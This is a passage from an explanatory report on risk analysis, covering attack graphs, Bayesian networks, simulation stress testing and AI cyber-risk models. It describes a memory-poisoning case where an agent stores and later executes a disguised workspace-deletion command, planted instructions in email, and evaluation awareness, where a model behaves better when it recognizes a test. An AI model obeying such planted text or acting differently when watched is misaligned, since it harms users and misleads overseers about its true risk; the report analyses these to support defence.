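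Another option is to draw the graph after the agent has run. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a graph of what an agent actually did. In one case, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent took it for a user's preference, stored it in long-term memory, and later retrieved it and carried it out. The audit traced the deletion back to the memory entry, and the entry back to the moment the agent saved it. A single run has a finite number of events, so this graph can be complete if the logs are. It comes too late to prevent the first deletion, but the analyst can use it to find a step to add to the next model.

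### Attackers who plan on the graph

So far the attacker has been a set of possible actions. Jha and colleagues also turn the graph into a Markov decision process, in which the attacker chooses at some nodes and chance decides at others. Let V(s) be the attacker's probability of reaching the goal from state s, and let s′ stand for the states that can follow s. Then

- at the goal, V(s) = 1
- where the attacker chooses, V(s) = max over s′ of V(s′)
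- where chance decides, V(s) = Σ over s′ of P(s→s′) × V(s′)

A computer applies the rules repeatedly until the values stop changing.

They tried this on the database network with invented probabilities. The intruder's best plan is to break into the other machine first, which goes unnoticed with probability 0.2, and continue from there, because no sensor watches the traffic between the two machines. If the administrator added a sensor there, this route would go unnoticed with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005. The intruder would then do better to attack the database machine directly, which goes unnoticed with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, the figure Jha and colleagues report. A sensor on the database machine itself would reduce the intruder's chance of going unnoticed only to 0.16. The calculation thus determines the attacker's choice, as the National Research Council had asked for in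 the case of terrorism.

The analyst must still supply every state, every action and the probability of each outcome. Where a probability is unknown, Jha and colleagues cautiously let the attacker pick the outcome. If the success rate of A→T is unknown in the six-action example, the attacker always succeeds there under this rule, and the chance of reaching T rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

The defender can also be a player, as in attack-defense trees. Suppose the defender can block one of the six actions and the attacker sees which one. Blocking an action that leaves S or arrives at T lowers the attacker's chance from 0.50 to 0.31, while blocking a crossing between A and B lowers it only to 0.47. To model this game, the analyst must also know what each side wants and can see. Solving it can be hard. Tan and colleagues have a fast method for graphs built by nesting series and parallel blocks, but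 even this small graph is not one of them because of the crossing between A and B.

An attacker usually starts without a map of the network. *Incalmo* (2025) points out that most attack-graph tools assume complete knowledge of it because they were designed for defenders. In Incalmo, language-model agents attack a network of many machines, and software updates the graph as they discover more of them. To spread to another machine, an agent can query the software for which one to try next. The system therefore doesn't need a complete map in advance, but it still has to recognize the weaknesses it encounters.

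Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) examine how well current tools do that in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*. They built graphs for an AI agent that looks for security holes in websites. Language models wrote the MulVAL rules, people inspected them, and three ordinary scanners supplied the facts. The test used 54 web-security puzzles with known solutions, and a graph typically took 25 seconds to build.

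For all 54 puzzles, the software found at least one path to a successful break-in. In 28 of them, the paths included all the weaknesses that the known solution uses. In 24, they included none. On average, 84 percent of a puzzle's paths were unrelated to the known solution. Some of those may be real alternatives, but the test did not check. An analyst who asked only whether an attacker could get in would have been right every time, but in 24 cases the graph would have pointed to the wrong weaknesses to fix. Stevanovic and Wachter have not yet tested whether an agent does better with the graph than with the scanners' raw output.

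## What do Bayesian networks add, and what do they still miss?

Most attack-graph tools take the facts about a system as settled. If a scanner reports a flaw, the software assumes that the flaw is there. A Bayesian network gives each fact a probability instead, and the analyst can revise it when evidence arrives. The network is a directed graph without cycles. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows leading to it, and each variable has a probability table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

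P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

### From tree to network

Any fault tree converts into a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, do it in three steps:

1. Make a variable for each leaf and give it the leaf's probability. A repeated leaf becomes a single variable with several arrows leaving it.
2. Make a variable for each gate and draw arrows to it from the gate's inputs.
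3. Fill the gate's table with ones and zeros. For an AND gate, only the row in which every parent is true gets a 1. For an OR gate, every row with at least one true parent does.

The tree for the email assistant becomes a network of six variables, four for the leaves and two for the gates. It gives a leak the same probability as before, 0.007988, because it is still the same model.

The network becomes more expressive once the analyst changes the tables. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes Bayesian networks as a generalization of fault trees in which conditional probabilities replace the fixed AND and OR. Portinale and Bobbio give the example of an industrial controller that stops if both of its power supplies fail. If the controller can borrow a third supply from other systems, and that supply is free 30 percent of the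 time when needed, the analyst changes the probability of stopping when both supplies are down from 1 to 0.7. A fault tree can also represent this, with an extra leaf for "the spare is in use". Variables in a Bayesian network can also have more than two states. The weather can be sun, rain or snow, and an object can be fully visible, partly hidden or largely hidden, so the analyst no longer has to decide how much hiding counts as a failure.

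The network also lets the analyst reason backward from a failure to its causes. Portinale and Bobbio's controller has three parallel channels, each with an input unit, a processor and an output unit. A voting device follows the majority. The probability that the controller has failed by 400,000 hours is 0.221. The table gives the probability that a given component of each kind is broken, before and after the analyst learns that the controller has failed.

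| Component | Before | After a system failure |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 0.175 | 0.384 |
| Output unit | 0.093 | 0.204 |
| Input unit | 0.106 | 0.172 |
| Voting device | 0.026 | 0.118 |

An input unit is more likely than an output unit to break, but after a system failure the output unit is more likely to be the broken one, because the processors can get a copy of the input signal from the other channels. A repair crew would want to know this. For the voting device, an analyst can calculate the probability by hand from the tree, without the network. A broken voting device always stops the controller, so the probability that it is broken after a system failure is 0.026/0.221 = 0.118. For the other components the calculation is longer, and network software does it automatically.

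Evidence for one cause can also make another less likely. If the email assistant leaks data, the probability that it sent the data by mistake rises from 0.002 to 0.25. If the company then finds a planted message among that week's mail, the probability of a mistake drops to 0.09, because the planted message could also explain the leak.

### One hundred planted messages

Suppose an attacker sends the email assistant 100 messages with planted instructions. Each message gets past the filter with probability 0.2, and the agent follows its instructions with probability 0.1, so each succeeds with probability 0.02. If all these events are independent, the probability that at least one message succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

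Now suppose the filter comes in two versions, and nobody knows which one the company has. With probability 0.2 it is the weak version, which misses every planted message, and otherwise it is the sound version, which misses none. A single message still succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. But all 100 messages fail if the filter is sound, and at least one almost certainly succeeds if it is weak, so the probability of a leak is about 0.20.

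| | Independent misses | Hidden filter version |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 messages succeeds | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Average number of successes | 2 | 2 |
| Next message succeeds, after 20 failures | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Next message succeeds, after one success | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The average is two successful attacks per company either way, but with a hidden version, the one company in five with the weak filter suffers about ten and the others suffer none.

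The hidden version lowers the probability of a leak because the 100 messages feed an OR gate. Under an AND gate, a shared cause raises the probability of the combined event. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives figures for two parts of a satellite antenna. A common cause that occurs with probability 0.108 raises the first part's failure probability from 0.019 to 0.187 and the second's from 0.013 to 0.143. If the parts are otherwise independent, both fail with probability 0.0031. Ignoring the common cause and multiplying their average failure probabilities gives 0.0010, about a third of the correct value.

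A fault tree can also give 0.20 if the analyst draws "the company has the weak filter" as a repeated leaf. The network is more convenient when the filter version only changes the chance of a miss. If the weak version misses 60 percent of planted messages and the sound one misses 10 percent, the average is still 20 percent, and the probability of at least one success is 0.71.

Each failed message is evidence about the filter. After 20 failures, the probability that it is weak is

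0.2 × 0.9²⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.03

The attacker can do this calculation too. Suppose sending a message costs 1 and a leak is worth 100. An attacker who believes that every message has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a leak will always send another. One who suspects that there are two versions gives up after eight failures, when the next message's chance of success has dropped below 1 percent, so the attack's overall probability of a leak is only 0.11. The attackers in the Estonian models could not reason this way because they never revise a probability. The network supplies the attacker's belief, but the analyst has to add the decision to stop, with its costs and payoffs.

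The company can learn which version of the filter it has more easily than the attacker can, because it can send itself one planted message and see whether the filter stops it, while the attacker sees only whether data comes back. This analysis depends on someone having thought that the filter might come in two versions. An analyst who had not would have left that variable out of the network and calculated 0.87.

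### Seeing bright images and making them bright

An engineer improving a system needs to know what a change will do, and correlations in data can mislead her. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented numbers for a car's camera-based object detector. The weather is sunny 60 percent of the time, rainy 30 percent and snowy 10 percent. It affects how bright objects look and also affects the detector directly. The detector misses 5.5 percent of objects overall.

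The table can be calculated from their figures. The first column is the share of objects missed among those that happen to have a given brightness, and the second is the share that would be missed if every object had that brightness.

| Brightness | Observed | Set by the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the recordings, the brightest objects are the ones the detector misses least. But 82.5 percent of them were recorded in sunshine, when the detector does well anyway. In each kind of weather, medium brightness is best. Weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together and so distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. In symbols, where *w* stands for the weather, the two columns are

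- observed: Σ over *w* of P(*w* | brightness) × P(miss | brightness, *w*)
- set: Σ over *w* of P(*w*) × P(miss | brightness, *w*)

The second formula keeps the weather at its normal frequencies because brightening an image does not change the weather.

Gansch and colleagues then compare two ways of adjusting images before the detector sees them. An engineer who relies on the correlation makes images brighter, and missed detections rise from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. An engineer who relies on the causal analysis shifts images toward medium brightness, and missed detections fall to 5.39 percent. The differences are small, but brightening the images makes the car less safe. The example assumes that the detector responds to an artificially brightened image as it would to a naturally bright one, which an engineer would have to test.

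Confounding cannot arise inside a fault tree, because the leaves are independent and have no common cause, but it can enter through the leaf probabilities. For example, an analyst who took the miss rate for dark images from the recordings would assign the leaf a probability of 8.2 percent and greatly overestimate the benefit of a device that brightens the images.

Their main comparison between a tree and a network uses a different system, again with constructed data. A car has two sensors and rarely fails to detect an object unless both miss it. Sensor 1 does badly with small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 with distant objects or in dense traffic. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the network, dense traffic and small size make it more likely that an object is hidden. For each condition, Gansch and colleagues calculated the Birnbaum importance, which measures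 how much the probability of the top event changes when the condition's probability changes. The values are in ten-thousandths.

| Condition | Fault tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 |
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 |
| Hidden object (occlusion) | 3.36 | 4.39 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 |

Occlusion moves from third place to first, and object size drops from second to last. An engineer who can afford only one improvement might therefore choose differently depending on the diagram. Gansch and colleagues attribute the change for occlusion to traffic, which hides objects from sensor 1 and also weakens sensor 2. Sensor 2 is therefore more likely than average to miss an object that is hidden from sensor 1. Some of the smaller shifts occur because Gansch and colleagues let the network's gates deviate slightly from perfect AND and OR.

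The 4.39 is itself a correlation, though, because it partly reflects the dense traffic in which hidden objects tend to appear. Better sensor placement might prevent occlusion, but it would not thin out the traffic. By their figures, missed detections are 2.49 times as frequent overall as among fully visible objects, but making every object fully visible would reduce them only by a factor of 1.97. An engineer who replaces a tree with a network and keeps using the tree's importance measure can therefore overestimate how much a fix would help. She can calculate the effect of the fix from the network, provided that its arrows run from causes to effects.

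Data alone often cannot show which way the arrows should point. If brightness and missed detections vary together, an arrow from missed detections to brightness fits the recordings as well as one from brightness to missed detections. People know that missed detections don't change the brightness of the road, so Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to fill in the probability tables from data. They have not yet validated the approach on a real system.

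### A state called "unknown"

A network can also have a state for things the analyst has not thought of. Gansch and Adee distinguish randomness, known gaps in knowledge and things missing from the model, and they represent all three in a network with two variables. In their example, a camera system classifies objects as cars, pedestrians or neither. Its designers expected only cars and pedestrians, but the network assigns a probability of 0.1 to the true object being "unknown".

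| True object | Car | Pedestrian | Car/pedestrian | None | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian (0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| Unknown (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The system never reports "car/pedestrian". That column represents the analyst's doubt about how well the system performs, so the probability that it recognizes a car is between 0.90 and 0.95. The row sums were added for this report. The last row should add up to 1 but adds up to 0.9, so the printed example contains an error, and Gansch and Adee do not say where the missing 0.1 belongs.

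With the extra state for unknown objects, the network gives a probability of about 0.63 that an unknown object is present when the system reports "none", or 0.66 if the missing 0.1 belongs under "none". The network also predicts that the system will report "none" for 11 or 12 percent of objects. If a test car reports it for 20 percent, the engineers have a reason to look at the recordings, where they may find a kind of object to add to the model. A network without the extra state would treat every "none" as a missed car or pedestrian.

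But the answer depends on the probability assigned to the unknown state, which nobody can measure before the unknown objects turn up. If the analyst had set it to 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability of an unknown object after a report of "none" would be 0.14. The last row is also a guess about how the camera reacts to things nobody has described. A kangaroo and a mattress on the road both count as "unknown", although the car may need to respond to them differently.

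The state therefore allows for things missing from the model without describing them. A fault tree can do much the same with a leaf called "some other cause", though without the updating. To deal with what is missing, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the driving environment more thoroughly, extending the model and continuing to observe cars after their release.

### What the tables cost

A variable with ten parents that are each true or false has a probability table of 1,024 rows. If each parent has three states, the table has 59,049. One common shortcut, the noisy-OR gate, needs only one number per parent, the probability that this parent alone would bring about the effect. The gate assumes that causes act separately, so it gives the effect probability zero when every cause present is harmless by itself. It would therefore miss the malicious skills that Dong and colleagues tested if each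 were harmless by itself.

Even small tables need a lot of data. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, used recordings from a real car with laser scanners. Experts drew a network of seven variables, including weather, reflections and occlusion, and software filled in each table by counting how often each outcome occurred. Because performance varies with an object's position, they divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 meters and gave each cell its own network. The area they covered holds 140 such cells, so their roughly 20,000 observations average about 140 per network, shared among all its tables. The rare combinations a safety engineer most wants to know about, such as a largely hidden object in snow, will often have no observations.

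A Bayesian network cannot contain loops. In the six-action attack graph, control of machine A can lead to control of machine B and vice versa, but a Bayesian network cannot include both arrows. The usual way around this is to copy every variable for each time step, so that control of A on Monday affects control of B on Tuesday. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider such extensions feasible but point out that they require estimating many more numbers.

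They also note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which they say is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. A Bayesian network can represent these links, but only if somebody can supply the probabilities. Otherwise, the analyst leaves the arrows out and assumes independence, as in a fault tree.

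### Estimating cyber risk from AI

Analysts began in 2025 and 2026 to use Bayesian networks to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose that developers and governments use these networks to tell when a model's contribution becomes intolerable. They prefer networks to fault trees because they think a tree's structure is too static for systems that keep changing. But the difference is smaller than this suggests, because new evidence changes a network's probabilities but not its list of variables. They accept that people must review the network's structure regularly.

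Their example is phishing. The variables include the AI's command of language and the company's email filter, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people clicked on 54 percent of fully automated AI messages, about the same rate as for messages by human experts and well above the 12 percent for traditional phishing. But the network is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities.

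Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did put numbers into networks, for nine scenarios that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They rejected attack trees because a tree for one typical company network would not represent the variety of real ones, data at that level of detail is scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. Instead, they divide each attack into up to 14 broad steps from MITRE ATT&CK, and the attacker has to succeed at every one. Some steps contain alternative techniques joined by OR.

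Logically, the network is still a small attack tree. Its main addition is that the estimates depend on how well the AI does on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. When the AI solves a harder task, the estimates for many steps change together, which captures some of the dependence between the steps. Murray and colleagues write that the network "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as finding the chance of success at one step given success at another that does not directly precede it. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the model cannot represent a partial theft of data.

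The starting figures assume that attackers get no real help from AI. They come from incident reports, police and government data, and security companies, and an expert checked each scenario. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A full set is 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten quantities at each of five imagined levels of AI ability, made in two rounds with a discussion in between. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure, and another gave the same value at all five levels.

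Language models acting as experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the language models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors. In some cases, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated from the language models' estimates.

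With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts attributed the falls to AI tools of the time hindering skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that these experts also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the starting figures, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average. At least part of the apparent fall thus comes from how the language models express uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and offer them so that experts can see where they disagree.

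The ranges in such models also leave out any doubt the expert has about whether the model includes the right steps. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general approach, they express the expert's uncertainty within the bounds of the model.

Nobody can yet check the totals against events because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, the disasters have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. The paper suggests weaker checks, such as whether the most important factors stay the same when the inputs change. These can show that a model is consistent but not that it is right. It also warns that using language models to estimate the dangers of language models may be circular. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which a network is given the data available before a known attack campaign to see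 whether it would have predicted the campaign.

Such a test would cover only kinds of attack that have already occurred, which are also the kinds for which the method works best. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. They assume that none do so today, so the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI's help still gives zero. The analyst has to make up the number of future attackers instead. Murray and colleagues say that a threat that AI makes possible and nobody has imagined would need a different approach, because there is no scenario to attach a number to.

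## What can simulation find that a diagram cannot?

A Bayesian network, like a tree or an attack graph, covers only the events that somebody included in it. In simulation-based analysis, the analyst instead runs the whole system, or a model of it, many times and records what goes wrong. This requires a source of situations to run it in and a test for whether a run has failed. Most methods add a search, which uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones toward failure.

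| | Aircraft collision warnings | Drone swarm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | warning software and simulated pilots | planned flight paths | agent with simulated email and files |
| Situations | pilots' maneuvers | wind | messages with planted instructions |
| Failure | aircraft pass too close | drones lose contact | agent does what the attacker wants |
| Search | looks for likely paths to a near-collision | collects many bad winds | other models rewrite failed attacks |

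Without a search, the analyst samples situations at random, each about as often as it would occur in reality, and estimates the failure rate from the share of runs that fail. This is a slow way to find out how a reliable system fails, because nearly every run ends without a failure.

### Steering toward a collision

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The simulator starts each encounter from a statistical model of American radar data. At every step, the search picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determines how the pilots fly next. The search therefore needs no access to the inner workings of the warning software. When the encounter ends, it gets a score:

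log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ* + (a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, otherwise minus the distance by which they missed)

Here *p*₁ to *pₙ* measure how likely each step was. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them, so among the paths that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. A path that needs two maneuvers of probability 0.1 each scores higher than a path that needs one maneuver of probability 0.001. The algorithm learns from the scores and tries promising choices more often in later attempts.

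The miss distance lets the algorithm learn from failed attempts. When an agent refuses, there is no obvious way to measure how close the attack came to succeeding, which may be one reason automated attackers like the one in *RAISED* can end up learning nothing.

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft, each with 2,000 iterations, and found a near-collision in 18. With three aircraft, they found one in 25 of 100. Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the software instructed a pilot to climb, and the pilot took the usual five seconds to react. Nothing had broken, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those seconds, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The software then instructed all three to follow the same climb rate, and they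 closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. An analyst could draw either case as a fault tree once the search had found it, but without the search would have had to think of it first. The developers of ACAS X already knew about the conflicting messages, so this result shows that the search finds real problems but doesn't show that it finds unknown ones.

The 18 near-collisions are also less impressive than they look. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 0.00017 in almost six million random encounters. At that rate, about 35 near-collisions would occur in 200,000 random encounters, which is the number of iterations the search ran. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that a search is worthwhile mainly when failures are much rarer than this.

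Simulation can find failures that occur in one system but not in another. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X side by side with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They kept 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting positions, and only ACAS X failed in 28 of them. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS failed. A developer who updates a language model every month could use the same method to look for harm that the new version causes and the old one did not.

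### What counts as a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them. In one scenario, a neural network trained to choose these disturbances needed about 800,000 simulation steps, while the tree search that Lee and colleagues had used needed about 491 million. In another, where the pedestrian's ordinary path already led to a collision, the tree search needed 1.85 million steps.

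The designer learned something only from that easier scenario. The car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it too little time to brake. The remedy was to make it look beyond the curb. In the other two scenarios the pedestrian turned toward the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. The search returned these cases because it counted any collision as a failure. To exclude them, the analyst would have to define which collisions are the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They built knowledge of driving into the search and found more failures, of more varied types.

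### Collecting failures and repairing them

A search for the likeliest failure gives the designer one thing to fix. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, collect many failures at once by drawing situations with a probability proportional to

P(*y*) × e^J(*y*)

where P(*y*) is how likely situation *y* is and J(*y*) is how badly the system does in it. The numbers below are invented, and show the effect for a swarm of drones that can meet three kinds of wind.

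| Wind | Probability | J | P × e^J | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Gust from the east | 0.08 | 4 | 4.37 | 69% |
| Gust from the north | 0.02 | 4 | 1.09 | 17% |

Gusts make up 10 percent of the weather but 86 percent of the samples, which include both east and north gusts. A method that searches for the nearest bad case might report only the east gust, and a swarm redesigned to survive that could still break up in a north one.

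The algorithm then repairs the design by drawing new designs, favoring those that do well on average in the current set of bad situations, and picking the best. A new design has new weak spots, so the algorithm collects a fresh set of bad situations for it and repeats the cycle.

In the main drone experiment, up to ten drones had to reach a goal without losing radio contact, in a wind described by 1,280 numbers. Dawson and Fan compared their method with two older ones, then tested every finished design on 100,000 random winds. Both older methods appeared to have repaired every failure they predicted, but the random winds revealed a long tail of further failures. The same happened with a simulated power grid. The new method's predictions matched the worst results in the random tests, though designs optimized on random situations sometimes did better on average.

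### What the analyst no longer has to list

By 2026, researchers were also testing language-model agents in simulations of this kind, such as the AgentDojo tasks. The attackers are often language models too, such as GPT-Red. For self-driving machines, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes how to construct difficult scenes automatically.

None of these tests begins with a list of failure events, so simulation suits systems whose failures nobody can list. The attacker can also learn during a simulation, as Kurakin and colleagues' agents did, whereas a leaf in a tree keeps the same probability after an attack. Simulation also shows interactions that no test of a single agent could have revealed, such as the spread of cheating through Vaid's networks.

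The analyst still has to list what the simulator can vary. Koren and colleagues' search could change six numbers for each pedestrian at each step, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements. It could find any combination of these, including ones that no engineer would have drawn. But it could not find that the car fails in fog or hits cyclists, because the simulator contained neither. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method predicts only failures that the simulator models. Still, leaving a variable out of a simulation is less damaging than leaving a leaf out of a tree, since a few variables can combine into a great many failures.

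### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so large that this chance is below 5 percent, the clean record is good evidence against it. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

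*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* simulated runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A tester with 3,000 clean runs can therefore claim a rate below 0.1 percent, but claiming a rate below one in a million takes three million clean runs. If each run simulates an hour of driving in real time, that is 342 years of driving, or 125 days on 1,000 computers. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and a change to the software restarts the count.

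The bound applies only when situations are drawn at random from those the system will meet, not when a search chooses its own cases. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft searches, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. Because the searches chose their own cases, the 18 that found a near-collision don't mean that 18 percent of real encounters end in one. Search is good for finding failures, but random sampling is better for estimating how often they happen.

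Knowing when failures occur can reduce the number of runs. Suppose the drones can lose contact only in strong gusts, and one flight in a thousand meets such a gust. The tester can then simulate only flights with strong gusts. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate in gusts is below 0.1 percent, and the rate over all flights is below 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This takes a thousandth of the runs needed when simulating all flights, but it works only if the drones are safe in calm air and the frequency of gusts is right. The calculation is a small event tree in which one probability comes from simulation.

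An adaptive attacker breaks the condition that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the company tests its email assistant on 3,000 planted messages copied from last year's attacks, and it resists them all. Attacks like last year's then succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time, but next year's attacker can write something else. Chen and colleagues' tests showed that success rates for old and adapted attacks can be very far apart, so the simulated attacker should adapt too. The runs must also be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten tests.

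### When the test differs from the world

Simulators can overstate or understate risk, and the one that Lee and colleagues built probably did both. The real ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it tells them to maneuver, so they are less likely to swerve suddenly toward another aircraft. The simulator omitted this effect, which made some near-collisions look more likely than they are. It also had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, which probably made other near-collisions look less likely. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated pedestrians, who on average walked straight ahead whatever the car did, could be more realistic. Dawson and Fan checked part of their work on real machines. A robot arm knocked over a bottle that it had to push aside, because its program did not allow for an uncertain center of mass. The repaired program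 pushed the bottle without toppling it.

Language models pose a further problem, known as evaluation awareness. They sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Software can do this without reasoning. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them.

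Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of simulated workplaces and always behaves well in them. Everywhere else, including in real use, it leaks data in 1 percent of runs. In 3,000 simulated runs, it will fail to recognize about 300 and leak data in about three of those. The measured rate is then 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true one. If it happens not to leak at all, a tester who counts all 3,000 runs will claim a rate below 0.1 percent, when the evidence supports only a rate below 3/300, or 1 percent. Adding more runs of the same kind does not help, because the model will still recognize about 90 percent of them. The tester has to make the simulation harder to recognize or study what the model does in real use.

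Analysts draw fault trees without the simulation model, so an error in the model affects a tree only if they take a leaf's probability from simulated runs.

### Turning runs back into trees

A failed run is one example of a failure, which the engineer still needs to explain. Lee and colleagues sorted their near-collisions into types by hand. With thousands of runs, software can look for a pattern in the failures and express it as a fault tree.

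*Fault Trees from Data* (Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2019) uses an evolutionary algorithm, the same kind of method that Jürgenson and Willemson applied to attack plans. The algorithm starts with two trees, one joining all the leaves with a single AND gate and the other with a single OR gate. It then makes random changes, such as turning an AND into an OR, moving a leaf, or swapping branches between two trees. It keeps the trees that reproduce the most records correctly and repeats the process.

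On 9,000 records of printer nozzles with eight possible causes of failure, the best tree was right 99.7 percent of the time, and domain experts approved it. The method needs a table that shows, for every record, whether each leaf and the top event occurred. It works less well when the table contains errors, and slows down as the number of leaves grows. In tests on artificial data, fixing the top two layers of the tree in advance made the algorithm more accurate and up to ten times faster.

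Overall accuracy can make such a tree look better than it is. If one record in a thousand is a failure, a tree that never predicts failure is right 99.9 percent of the time. The later algorithm in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2022) weighs several criteria at once, which can include measures based on the minimal cut sets in the data. *Fault Tree Inference using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms and Confusion Matrix-based Metrics*, by Jimenez, Rusnac and colleagues, extends that algorithm with measures drawn from a table that counts missed failures and false alarms separately.

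Fault trees need true-or-false inputs, but sensors record continuous values such as temperature and pressure. In *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, Verkuil, Budde and Bucur (2022) first used software to find the threshold for each sensor that best separated faulty days from normal ones. They then learned 44 trees from 31 million daily records of Dutch domestic heaters, covering 27 sensor readings and 11 kinds of failure. They scored each tree from −1 to 1 by how closely its output matched the failure, on data in which half the days were faulty.

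| Failures | Best score |
|---|---|
| Two low-temperature warnings | 0.96 |
| Most other kinds | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Sensor fault at self-check | no significant tree |

If a tree with a score of 0.3 predicts failure on half the days, it is right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even the best results are partly circular. The heater issues one of the two warnings when the supply-water sensor reads 0 °C. The main leaf of the tree learned for that warning is that the same sensor's lowest reading was 0 °C or less, so the algorithm had largely recovered the warning's definition. A second tree for the same warning, with a score of 0.95, relies on two other sensors recording 327.67 °C, the highest value they can store, which is a sign of a faulty sensor rather than a hot boiler. Verkuil and colleagues say that their trees contain correlations, not proven causes, so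 failures may continue after an engineer fixes a leaf.

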